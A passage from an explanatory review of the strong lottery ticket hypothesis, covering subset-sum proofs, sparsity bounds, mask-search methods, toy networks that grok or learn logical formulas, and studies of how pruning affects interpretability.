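−0.735 + 0.871 + 0.153 − 0.594 + 0.947 = 0.642.

The error shrinks quickly as more of the ten values become available, in the order listed:

| Values available | Subsets | Closest sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.412 | 0.228 |
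| 3 | 8 | 0.548 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.603 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.628 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.642 | 0.002 |

Each extra value doubles the number of subsets, while the range of their sums grows only slowly, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums nearly halves. Reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε subsets, and so about log₂(1/ε) values. That is about 7 values for an error of 0.01, 10 for 0.001 and 20 for one in a million. Reaching an error of one in a million with a single value instead of a sum would take about a million draws.

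This argument is only rough, because subsets share values, so their sums are not independent. George Lueker proved a rigorous version in 1998. He showed that there is a constant C such that C · log(2/min(ε, δ)) values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 are enough to reach every target between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability at least 1 − δ.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) applied Lueker's theorem to networks in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. Orseau and colleagues independently proved a logarithmic bound by instead building each weight from pieces of decreasing size, as binary notation does. For example, 0.637 is about 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/128 + 1/256. A uniform distribution seldom supplies the very small pieces accurately enough, so they drew the random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero. Because the draws never match the pieces exactly, their proof uses powers of 2/3 instead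 of 1/2.

### From one weight to a whole network

In Pensia and colleagues' construction, the numbers being added are products of two random weights. A hidden unit with an incoming weight of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 adds 0.4*x* to the next layer when its input *x* is positive, and nothing when *x* is negative. The mask keeps hidden units whose products sum to the target weight. A second group of hidden units, with negative incoming weights, does the same for negative inputs. A single weight of 0.64 might therefore become ten hidden units, five in each group.

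These hidden units are reusable. Each has a separate outgoing weight to every unit in the next layer, so the mask can pick one subset for the first of those units and a different subset for the second. As a result, a target layer of width *d* needs an added layer of width

C · d · log(d²ℓ / min(ε, δ)).

For the earlier target of three layers of 100 units, this is about 1,500 times the unspecified constant C, compared with nine quadrillion in the first proof. Pensia and colleagues calculate that Orseau and colleagues' construction must be wider by a further factor of *d*.

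No construction can use far fewer random weights, at least for shallow networks. A random network with *n* weights has at most 2ⁿ subnetworks. A layer with d² weights has about (1/2ε)^(d²) versions that differ by more than the permitted error, and each needs its own subnetwork. So *n* must be at least about d² · log₂(1/2ε). For a layer of 10,000 weights and ε = 0.001, that is nearly 90,000 random weights.

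Pensia and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, which had 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. They approximated each weight with a subset of random numbers, without losing accuracy. The approximation used 3.7 million random numbers, about nine per weight, and took 21.5 hours to compute on 36 processor cores.

Other researchers have extended the proofs to more kinds of network. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a random convolutional network only needs to be larger than its target by a logarithmic factor. A random network can also have just one more layer than its target, instead of twice as many, if it is wider by another logarithmic factor.

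### How sparse the subnetworks can be

The first proof showed that an enormous random network contains a small subnetwork that works. The logarithmic proofs need a much smaller random network, but they no longer guarantee that the subnetwork is sparse. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that essentially all the subnetworks in Pensia and colleagues' theorem keep a fixed share of the random weights, however large the network is. In the example with ten values, the best subset used half of them.

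To control the sparsity, Natale and colleagues allowed only subsets of a fixed size. Ten values have 252 subsets of five but only 45 subsets of two, so reaching the same precision with smaller subsets takes more values. In general, the number of ways to keep a share γ of *n* values is about 2 to the power n · H(γ), where

H(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ).

They proved that the size of the random network has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/H(γ), and that this is close to the best possible. If the target and the error stay the same, and we ignore smaller logarithmic effects, their formula gives:

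| Sparsity | H(γ) | Size of the random network | Number of weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 | 0.18 |

The last two columns are relative to the first row. Shrinking the subnetwork to a quarter of its size requires starting from a random network twelve times as large. Even then, the subnetwork usually has more weights than the target it copies. Sparsity is high here because the random network is large, not because the function has become simpler.

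### Searching for the subnetworks

The proofs assume that whoever picks the mask can see the target network. The subset-sum method can be carried out in practice, but only by someone who has already trained the target, so it only translates a trained network into a mask.

This translation has become much faster. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) covers networks whose weights can take only a limited set of values, as on low-precision hardware. When the random values are whole numbers between −M and M, a subset can sum to the target exactly, and the number of values needed grows with log M. The paper reports solving enough subset-sum problems for a network the size of ResNet-50, with 25 million eight-bit weights, in about 33 minutes on a single processor.

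Without a target network, the search must use labelled examples. Malach and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. Such an algorithm would also find the best small network for any set of data, which is known to be hard. Ordinary training faces the same worst case and still works well in practice, so the result doesn't rule out good methods. Natale and colleagues describe work by Fischer and Burkholz, who planted sparse strong tickets in random networks and ran search algorithms on them. They concluded that sparse tickets usually exist for common tasks but the algorithms fail to find them.

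Edge-popup often produces less accurate networks than ordinary training does. In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), its average accuracy was noticeably lower in every comparison. The paper proposes a genetic algorithm as an alternative, which can change how many connections it removes, whereas edge-popup keeps a fixed share.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replaced the ranking of scores with a gate for each weight:

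z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise)).

The gate multiplies the weight, and training adjusts μ while the weight stays at its random value. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gate with μ = 0.5 is at least partly open 84% of the time. This probability changes smoothly with μ, so the loss can include a penalty on the expected number of open gates. After training, the method drops the noise and keeps the weights with a positive μ.

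On CIFAR-10, their random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy at 90.5% sparsity, while edge-popup reached the same accuracy at 50% sparsity. They also applied the search to two Transformer image classifiers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an input. ViT-base reached 76% accuracy at 90% sparsity. Swin-T reached 80% at 50% sparsity, compared with 87.26% when fully trained.

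Tsayag and Lindenbaum understate the loss of accuracy when they call it minimal. A trained ResNet-20, with only about 271,000 weights, gets more than 91% on CIFAR-10. Their 96% for Lenet on handwritten digits is two points below the best learned masks of Zhou and colleagues from 2019. Their advance is in making strong tickets sparser, but these tickets are still not competitive with trained networks.

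Natale and colleagues note that these searches generally take as much computation as training, since both run a backward pass for every batch of examples, and that the searches need a larger network to search in.

### What the proofs leave out

Unlike the original hypothesis, which is about training, the strong version is about subnetworks that perform well without it. A strong ticket that matched the trained dense network would technically satisfy Frankle and Carbin's conditions on accuracy and speed, because it would need no training steps. But the theorems guarantee only that a random network contains copies of networks that are narrower and about half as deep. They therefore don't show that a Lenet of ordinary size contains a subnetwork as good as the trained Lenet. They also give no reason to expect that gradient descent would improve a subnetwork found by iterative magnitude pruning,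 which in Lenet has an accuracy of at most about 40% before training.

Orseau and colleagues asked whether pruning might be the most important thing that gradient descent does. This idea is close to the lottery ticket conjecture, but the theorems prove only that applying a mask to a random network could achieve what training does. They don't prove that ordinary training works by pruning.

The proofs do not make networks easier to read, and their construction produces a copy that is harder to read than the target. The copy has ten hidden units with random-looking weights where the target had one weight of 0.64. The sum of the products of these weights is meaningful, but the individual weights are not, and another random draw would have produced different ones.

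### The information in a mask

Writing down a number between 0 and 1 to a precision of 0.001 takes about ten binary digits. Approximating it with a masked set of random values takes about ten values, so the mask also has about ten binary digits. The mask therefore holds the information that training had stored in the weights, and the counting argument for the lower bound extends this to whole layers.

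Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, applied this idea to winning tickets, where both the mask and the remaining weights can carry information. They define an effective number of parameters which, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

p_eff = (number of weights left) + I(m; D).

The second term is the mutual information between the mask *m* and the training data D. It measures, in bits, how much the data determine the mask, and it is zero for a mask chosen at random.

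A network with a million weights at 99% sparsity keeps 10,000 of them. If the mask is random, p_eff is about 10,000. There are about 2^81,000 ways to choose which weights to keep, so a mask chosen using the data could contain up to 81,000 bits of information about the data. At that maximum, p_eff would be about 91,000, nine times as high as with the random mask, even though both networks keep the same number of weights.

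Kumar and colleagues proved that this number limits how smooth a network can be if it has partly memorized noisy data. Suppose that there are *n* training examples with *d* numbers each, and that the network's training error is below the noise level by ε. The steepest rate at which its output changes with its input is then at least of the order of

ε · √(nd / p_eff).

This is because a network can match random errors in the labels only if something in it depends on those errors. If neither the weights nor the mask contains enough information about them, the network has to change its output abruptly between neighbouring examples, which tends to make it fragile. In the example, the informed mask could lower the minimum steepness by a factor of three.

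This could explain why SNIP and other methods that prune at initialization perform poorly. Iterative magnitude pruning produces its masks over many rounds of training, so they can contain far more information about the data.

The explanation rests on an assumption that is hard to check, because mutual information can be measured only in tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues instead tested how much noisy data sparse networks could memorize. At the same sparsity, networks with masks from iterative magnitude pruning memorized more than networks pruned at initialization, on random data, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The theory predicts this result, but it would also occur if those masks were better for some other reason. The theorem sets only a minimum, so adding information to a mask doesn't guarantee a better network. It also doesn't apply to large language models that see each example only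 once, since they don't memorize noise in the required sense.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem rules out a good mask at high sparsity that contains almost no information about the data. They suggest that finding tickets without training the dense network may be infeasible, but the theorem doesn't show this, because it constrains only the information in the mask, not the computation used to find it. As they acknowledge, it allows a brute-force search that tests every mask on the data. It also allows edge-popup, which uses the data to choose a mask without training any weights.

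A random network large enough for the theorems to apply contains a subnetwork that approximates each target network of a given size, including one that recognizes dogs and one that labels every dog a cat. The random weights don't favour any of these subnetworks, so choosing the one that recognizes dogs requires labelled pictures of dogs. Selecting a mask is therefore a form of learning, and it is misleading to say that the random network already "knows" how to classify images. This also matters when researchers search for circuits by optimizing masks over a trained model.

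## Toy networks whose solution can be read directly

Nobody knows in advance what the hidden units of an image classifier should compute, so an experiment can show that a winning ticket trains well but not what its mask has kept. Some researchers have therefore looked for tickets in much smaller networks, trained on tasks whose solutions they could work out or had built in.

### A network that learns a logical formula

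Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula consists of clauses of four variables, such as "x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all true", and the whole formula is true if at least one clause is. Most of their examples have 8 or 16 clauses and 16 or 32 hidden units. The network works in three steps:

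1. A square matrix C₀ turns the input variables x into mixtures, x′ = C₀x. This step stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper network.
2. The hidden units compute ReLU(W₁x′ + b₁). Pruning affects only W₁.
3. The output layer multiplies the hidden activations by its own weights W₂ and adds them up.

Because W₁x′ = W₁C₀x, the matrix C₁ = W₁C₀ holds the effective weight of every hidden unit on every original variable. The raw weights in W₁ apply to mixtures of those variables, so W₁ looks random even in a trained network, with or without a mask. If C₀ left each variable unchanged, W₁ and C₁ would be identical. The first layer of a digit classifier takes unmixed pixels as input, so Han and colleagues could see from its mask which part of the image mattered.

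In C₁, training produces recognizable sign patterns, which Bebchuk and Shavit call codes. A unit that pushes the output toward "true" tends to have positive weights on all four variables of a clause, so with a suitable bias it activates only when all four are true. A unit that pushes toward "false" tends to have one positive and three negative weights, so it responds when one variable is true without the others. A near-code has at most one wrong sign. A code can appear at any combination of a hidden unit and a clause, so 32 units and 16 clauses give 512 locations.

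### How a mask can create a code

Suppose that C₀ turns the four variables of a clause into the mixtures x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄. A mask then removes one of a unit's four starting weights:

| | Weights on the four mixtures (W₁) | Effective weights on x₁ to x₄ (C₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4 | −0.1, 0.5, 0.9, −0.1 |
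| After masking | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 |

Removing one weight changed all four effective weights. Two of them had the wrong sign for an all-positive code, and now none do. Another mask could just as easily have destroyed a code.

This helps to explain a run that Bebchuk and Shavit follow from start to finish. Their mask keeps the 25% of W₁ with the largest trained weights:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
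|---|---|
| Dense, after training | 0.978 |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 0.725 |
| Mask applied to the starting weights, before retraining | 0.856 |
| Masked network after retraining | 0.963 |

Accuracy falls to 0.725 because some of the dense network's codes also depended on the small weights and disappear when those are removed. Applied to the starting weights, however, the same mask creates many codes that the dense network did not have at the start. Bebchuk and Shavit think this is why the supermasks of Zhou and colleagues worked without any training. Whether an accuracy of 0.856 is impressive depends on how often the formula is true, since a network that always gave the more common answer would also be right much of the time.

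Retraining then adds more codes and moves some of them. For one clause, masking had produced an all-positive code on a unit that would have ended up with four such codes. Training moved this code to another unit, leaving the first with three. The retrained network came close to the dense network's accuracy, though its codes were arranged very differently.

### A ticket as a set of locations

Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket is a set of locations that start near useful codes, and that the mask is only one way of producing it. In their definition, a set of locations P is a ticket if there is a mask for which:

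- the mask keeps no more than a chosen share of W₁;
- P contains exactly the locations that are close to one of the dense network's final codes when the mask is applied to the starting weights;
- the masked network, after training, has an error at most ε above the dense network's.

Different masks can leave the same locations close to codes, so one ticket can have several masks. But the definition alone doesn't show that these locations explain the ticket's success, because any mask that trains well satisfies it, whatever locations it leaves close to codes.

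The researchers also argue that a ticket preserves a family of codes, regardless of which unit carries each one. A code here is a specific sign pattern for a specific clause. As evidence, they report that sparse networks recover more of the dense network's codes if a code may appear on any unit than if it must appear on the same one. But matching a code on any unit is easier, so this difference alone is weak evidence.

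A comparison with random masks is more informative. A dense layer with 16 units and 16 inputs has 256 weights, as does a layer with 32 units and half its weights removed. The researchers chose the half to remove either at random or by training the dense 32-unit network and applying a rule similar to Optimal Brain Surgeon. These are averages over five runs for each of three kinds of C₀:

| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Dense 32-unit network's codes found on the same unit | Final codes that began as near-codes |
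|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, dense | 256 | 70.7% | – | 60.9% |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 20.0% | 54.6% |
| 32 units, ticket from starting values | 256 | 76.7% | 52.8% | 69.3% |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| 32 units, dense | 512 | 77.1% | – | 59.4% |

Spreading the weights over more units raised accuracy even when the mask was random. The ticket's mask raised it further, almost to the level of a dense layer with twice as many weights. Before retraining, near-codes were equally common under both masks, at about 37% of all locations, but the ticket's mask had more of them at the locations where the trained network would need codes.

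These averages are also a reason for caution about the example run. On average, the dense starting weights already had near-codes at 38.9% of locations, so the ticket's mask did not increase their number overall. The example may differ because it counted exact codes and removed 75% of the weights instead of 50%.

Many of the near-codes present at the start disappeared during dense training, especially from units with several of them, which suggests that clauses compete for units under superposition. The mask's advantage also depends partly on the starting weights. It shrank when Bebchuk and Shavit kept the mask from the trained network but drew new starting weights, as it had for Frankle and Carbin's masks.

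If locations are what matter, it should be possible to choose a good mask by looking for emerging codes. The researchers ranked locations by how close they were to a code and how fast they were approaching one, then kept the weights that contributed most to the highest-ranked locations. Early in training, these masks recovered more codes than masks based on weight size, SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. They were only slightly more accurate than masks based on weight size, which caught up later. The method requires knowing C₀ and the clauses, so it tests the explanation but cannot be used to prune an ordinary network.

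### A small subnetwork takes over

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers can therefore compare a poor solution and a good one within the same training run.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three from the examples, and there are 9,880 possibilities. It had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

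At various points in training, the researchers removed the units with the smallest incoming weights, as many as they could without changing any of the network's predictions. While the network was memorizing, they had to keep a large share of its units. When accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, the number they had to keep fell by orders of magnitude. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

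At first, the incoming weights of these units were about as large as those of other units. Shortly before the jump, they began to grow rapidly while the other units' weights slowly shrank. The small subnetwork soon reproduced the full network's answers by itself, and the remaining units became worse at doing so. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes well.

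The final sizes suggest how the network computes the product. Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have eight combinations, so a network can use eight units, one to detect each combination. The researchers also constructed a version with six units. Because every subnetwork had six or eight units, they speculated that the networks had learned something like these constructions. But a network with only four units can also compute the product, although training never produced one. Confirming the explanation would therefore require examining the weights, not just the sizes.

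In a second experiment, with a small Transformer, the dense subnetwork wasn't simply memorizing either. Before grokking, its accuracy on new addition problems matched the share it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On new division problems, where the order matters, its accuracy at that stage was close to zero.

The takeover resembles what the lottery ticket conjecture describes. But Merrill and colleagues did not reset the small subnetwork and train it alone, so they did not test whether it had favourable starting values. The subnetwork's starting weights did not stand out in size.

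### Tickets from a network that has grokked

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) worked mainly with addition modulo 67, in which numbers start again from 0 after 66, so 40 + 50 gives 23. They trained a network with 48 hidden units on 40% of 2,211 pairs of numbers. At different points in training, they removed the smallest 60% of the weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained the resulting subnetwork.

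Tickets taken from the dense network before about 25,000 epochs, when it did not yet generalize fully, did not generalize fully either. Tickets taken later, which the researchers call grokked tickets, learned to answer new examples at almost the same time as the training examples. A general speedup does not explain this, because tickets with more of their weights removed took longer to learn the training examples, but the further delay before they generalized was shorter in proportion to that time. Removing about 70% of the weights worked best, and at 90% the tickets no longer generalized. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in small Transformers and on other tasks, including sparse parity and handwritten digits.

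Minegishi and colleagues ran two controls to test simpler explanations. Pruning reduces the total size of the starting weights, so they scaled down a dense network's weights to match, but it still generalized much later than the ticket. They also tried equally sparse networks with random masks or masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, and these did worse than the dense network. They concluded that the ticket's structure was responsible for its earlier generalization. But neither control separates the effect of the mask from that of the starting weights it was found with.

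Addition modulo 67 has a solution that researchers can recognize in the weights. A network can place the numbers around a circle, 360/67 or about 5.4 degrees apart, so that adding numbers means adding angles. The numbers 40 and 50 are at about 215 and 269 degrees. Their sum is 484 degrees, or 124 after a full turn, which is the position of 23. Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that a small Transformer solves the task with waves of this kind. It scores each possible answer *c* with terms of the form

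cos(2πk(a + b − c)/67),

where *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency of the wave. Every such term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, so several of them together make it stand out.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for these waves in the hidden units' effective weights on the 67 numbers, which they computed, like Bebchuk and Shavit, by multiplying the first layer's weights by the input embedding matrix. The waves were clearly visible in the grokked ticket after 2,000 epochs, when the dense network's weights still looked random. Masks chosen before training did not show the waves, but the grokked ticket's mask did, so someone who knows the solution can see part of it in that mask.

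The researchers also started from a network that had only memorized its examples and trained it further in three ways. They continued ordinary training with weight decay, used edge-popup to select connections without changing the weights, or did both. These are the average accuracies on new examples:

| Further epochs | Weight decay | Edge-popup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
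| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Removing connections was therefore enough to make a network that had memorized its examples mostly generalize. But choosing which connections to remove is a form of learning. Ordinary training had also overtaken edge-popup by epoch 1,000, and edge-popup's early lead is uncertain because results at epoch 600 varied widely between runs.

In an appendix, Minegishi and colleagues found that a grokked ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalized without weight decay, which the dense network needs in order to grok. They suggest that weight decay helps because it leads the network to a good structure, which the ticket already has.

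### A teacher and a student

In the two previous tasks, researchers had to work out which units mattered. Another approach is to generate the data with a network whose weights are known. Thériault, Tosello and Tantari (2024), in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting*, did this with restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn a probability distribution and can generate new examples from it. A "teacher" generates the examples and a "student" learns from them. Each hidden unit has a pattern, which is its list of weights on the *N* visible units. The overlap between a teacher's pattern ξ* and a student's pattern ξ is

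Q = (1/N) Σᵢ ξ*ᵢ ξᵢ.

If all weights are 1 or −1, the overlap is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The researchers used methods from statistical mechanics to calculate what happens when a student has more hidden units than its teacher and the teacher's patterns are unrelated to each other. In the solution that their calculation favours, some of the student's units each learn one of the teacher's patterns, and the spare units learn none. A student without the spare units could learn the teacher's patterns equally well. The number of examples per visible unit at which learning becomes possible is

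α = (T* · T)²,

where T* and T are the teacher's and the student's temperatures, which set the level of noise. If both are 0.83, learning begins at about 0.48 examples per visible unit, however many hidden units the two networks have. The calculation is for very large *N* and uses an approximation that may not be exact when the two networks differ in size, but it agreed well with simulations.

The result shows that a large student contains a smaller one that is just as good after training, but it doesn't show that the smaller one had lucky starting values. To test whether it did, the researchers trained a student with eight hidden units on data from a teacher with four. For the candidate ticket, they kept the four units whose trained patterns had the largest norms, reset them to their starting values and trained them again. As a control, they trained four units with new random values. The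 candidate ticket at first approached the teacher's patterns faster than the control did.

This experiment removes whole units, so it leaves no pattern of connections inside each unit, and any advantage must come from the starting values. Liu and colleagues found no such advantage when they removed whole channels from image classifiers, although they measured final accuracy, not speed early in training. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, still presents the set-up only as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

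### From toy networks to large ones

Each of these tasks has a short exact solution, and researchers recognized parts of it in the networks because they already knew what to look for. Large models have no known list of features to look for. Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that sparse autoencoders could approximate one. These are auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Any errors in that list would carry over to the measurements of codes and distances.

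Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to "a small neural network computing Boolean formulae" and caution that it may not carry over to other networks. They found the same kinds of codes in networks with up to 256 hidden units, but they don't claim that these codes exist in other architectures. Even their small networks contained other sign patterns that the two main codes don't fully explain. They do expect other networks to share the general process, in which a mask changes the features a network starts with and training then sharpens some of them. Their results also suggest that the choice of mask may matter less in large networks, since all the methods they compared reached nearly perfect accuracy at 128 to 256 units.

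Merrill and colleagues claim to explain grokking only "in a specific setting". They speculate that the rapid growth of a few units could also cause abilities to appear suddenly in large language models. As preliminary evidence, they cite reports that the weights of the language model T5 grew steadily during training and that a small set of very large weights accounts for much of what some language models predict. Minegishi and colleagues likewise describe their tasks as simple and leave applying mask searches to large image and language models for future work.

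## Concepts, attribution maps and wiring diagrams in pruned networks

Researchers knew what a solution to modular addition or a logical formula looks like, so they could search the weights for it. Nobody knows what a solution looks like for recognizing photographs, so studies of pruned image classifiers measure something more limited, such as whether single units match human concepts or whether an attribution map falls on the object in the picture. Some of these studies also compare networks that differ widely in accuracy, which makes it hard to tell what pruning itself changed.

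### Units that match a concept

Frankle and Bau made the most direct test in 2019. They considered three hypotheses:

- Pruning has no substantial effect on interpretability until it also lowers accuracy.
- Pruning improves interpretability, because superfluous weights obscure the simpler function that the network has learned.
- Pruning reduces interpretability, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its representations, which obscures the concepts in them.

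Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 20% a round and rewound the surviving weights to their values at an early training step each time. They write that they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but they must mean the lowest. The methods they cite remove the smallest weights, and a network without its largest weights could hardly have kept its accuracy.

They then applied network dissection, with its overlap threshold of 0.05, to 2,048 units near the end of the network, where they expected to find concepts such as objects and scenes.

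In all three trials, each with different random starting values, the number of interpretable units stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights were left, then gradually declined. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern, and accuracy began to fall at the same point. These results support the first hypothesis. Frankle and Bau's summary that nothing changes until more than 90% of the weights are gone slightly overstates the result, since the decline began after about 83% had been removed.

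The total number of interpretable units can stay constant while individual units change. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, so about 55% of the original interpretable units kept their concept. In the trial that Frankle and Bau broke down by type of concept, objects and scenes appeared and disappeared more than simpler concepts did, and were more likely to be lost under extreme pruning.

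It is hard to say whether 55 is a lot, because retraining the dense network from the same early step would also change some units, and Frankle and Bau did not measure how many. We should expect some consistency anyway, since the pruned networks start from the dense network's early weights, and Evci and colleagues found that tickets tend to return to the solution they came from.

The test also covers only the removal of individual connections, which leaves every unit in place. Frankle and Bau thought that removing whole channels might make a network less interpretable by reducing its capacity, or might raise the percentage of interpretable units if the removed channels had never been necessary. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* applied both kinds of pruning to GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and found no significant relationship between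 the amount of pruning and its unit-level interpretability score. This agrees with Frankle and Bau but is weak support, because the score can be high even for networks with almost no accuracy, so it could also miss an effect of pruning.

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) examined tickets before retraining. They ran eight rounds of IMP on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, removing 40% of the weights each time and resetting the rest to their initial values. After each reset, they counted how many units in the last group of layers matched a concept. Their labelling method compares a unit's activations with those of a model trained on images and text, so it requires no pixel labels.

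The share of interpretable units rose with pruning, even though the surviving weights still had their random starting values. Some units that matched no concept after one round of pruning matched a colour after four. Khan and colleagues relate this to Zhou and colleagues' finding that masking achieves part of what training does. The result also resembles the codes that masks created in Bebchuk and Shavit's logical networks. However, a unit with few inputs left might respond to something as simple as a colour no matter which inputs remain. Only a comparison with random masks could show that the effect depends on which weights the learned mask keeps.

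### Attention heads in BERT

If pruning removes whole parts of a network, the parts that remain might show what the network needs for a task. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* tested this idea on attention heads. A head determines how much information each word takes from every other word. BERT has 144 heads, and blocks of ordinary units process their results.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks. They estimated the importance of each head and block by how much a small change in its contribution would affect the loss, then removed the least important ones as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They did this five times per task, with different random starting values for the small classifier on top.

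If the surviving heads held the linguistic knowledge a task requires, mostly the same heads should survive in every run. Agreement between runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance, so at any point removing any of many different heads would have worked about equally well.

They also classified the heads by their attention patterns. Some heads always attend to the next word or to punctuation, which suggests a simple function. Others have irregular patterns that might reflect grammar or meaning. The correlation between having an irregular pattern and surviving in all five runs was 0.015, or 0.025 after accounting for the size of the inputs. An irregular pattern shows only that a head could have a meaningful function, so this measure may count heads that don't have one.

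After retraining, randomly selected heads and blocks mostly did as well as the ones chosen by pruning. When the researchers pruned individual weights instead, random selections did worse. They point out that linguistic knowledge may lie in combinations of heads, which their analysis would miss. Still, a subnetwork that changes with the classifier's random initialization is a poor guide to how BERT performs a task, because another run would have selected a different subnetwork.

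### Attribution maps of tickets

Several studies use Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from the activations of a late convolutional layer. If Aₖ is the activation map of channel *k*, the heat map for a class is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ),

where αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to the activations in Aₖ. Suppose that one channel detects beaks and has an α of 0.5, while another detects leaves and has an α of −0.2. A place where both have an activation of 2 gets a value of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

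In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) made attribution maps for a bird species classifier and a skin lesion classifier across 15 rounds of pruning. They also trained a simple model to predict each class from concepts detected in the network's features, such as "grey breast", and listed the three concepts with the largest weights.

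For the house sparrow, the dense network's top concepts were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. With 23% of the weights left, the top concepts were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the pruned network's list included a typical pigment network, which the researchers call clinically irrelevant to malignancy. The heat maps also changed. In the researchers' example, the dense network's map covered the bird's body, while the pruned network's also marked the background.

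Ghosh and Batmanghelich conclude that heavy pruning shifts networks away from relevant concepts and pixels, which may explain their loss of accuracy. But the bird classifier's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of its weights left, so these networks were not winning tickets. Any classifier that is wrong about half the time, pruned or not, would probably have worse explanations. The lists of concepts may also be unstable, since a single round that removed 10% of the weights had already put the cone-shaped bill in the house sparrow's top three. A different list is not necessarily worse, because several combinations of features can identify the same bird.

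In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) applied iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) to ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. They avoided the problem of falling accuracy, since the network with 70% of its weights removed had an accuracy of 83.99%, compared with 84.15% for the dense network.

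They compared maps from plain gradients with maps from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They measured how concentrated each map is with the Gini index. For four pixels, the index is 0 if they share the attribution equally and 0.75 if one pixel has all of it. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

They also tested whether a map marks pixels that matter to the network, by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with neutral values and measuring how fast accuracy fell. Finally, they used a method called CRAFT to find recurring patterns in the network's activations on cropped pieces of images, and judged by eye whether the pieces in each group belonged together:

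| Measure | Share of weights removed at the best results |
|---|---|
| Concentration, plain gradients | About 10% |
| Concentration, integrated gradients | About 20% |
| Fall in accuracy, plain gradients | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy, integrated gradients | 50% to 70% |
| Sharpness of the maps, judged by eye | 10% to 30% |
| Coherence of the concepts, judged by eye | 0% to 20% |

Suwal and colleagues conclude that light to moderate pruning helps interpretability and heavy pruning harms it, but the pixel-replacement test with integrated gradients gave its best results for the most heavily pruned networks. A faster fall in accuracy in this test could also mean that pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels of any kind, rather than that their attribution maps are better.

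The finding about concepts differs more clearly from Frankle and Bau's. From 30% pruning onward, groups that had contained colourful parachutes against the sky began to mix parachutes with water and unrelated textures, even though accuracy peaked at 30%, at 85.58%. Concepts seemed to become less coherent before accuracy fell. But the evidence comes from one class and relies on the researchers' visual judgement. The methods also differ, since CRAFT identifies patterns across many units, while network dissection examines units one by one.

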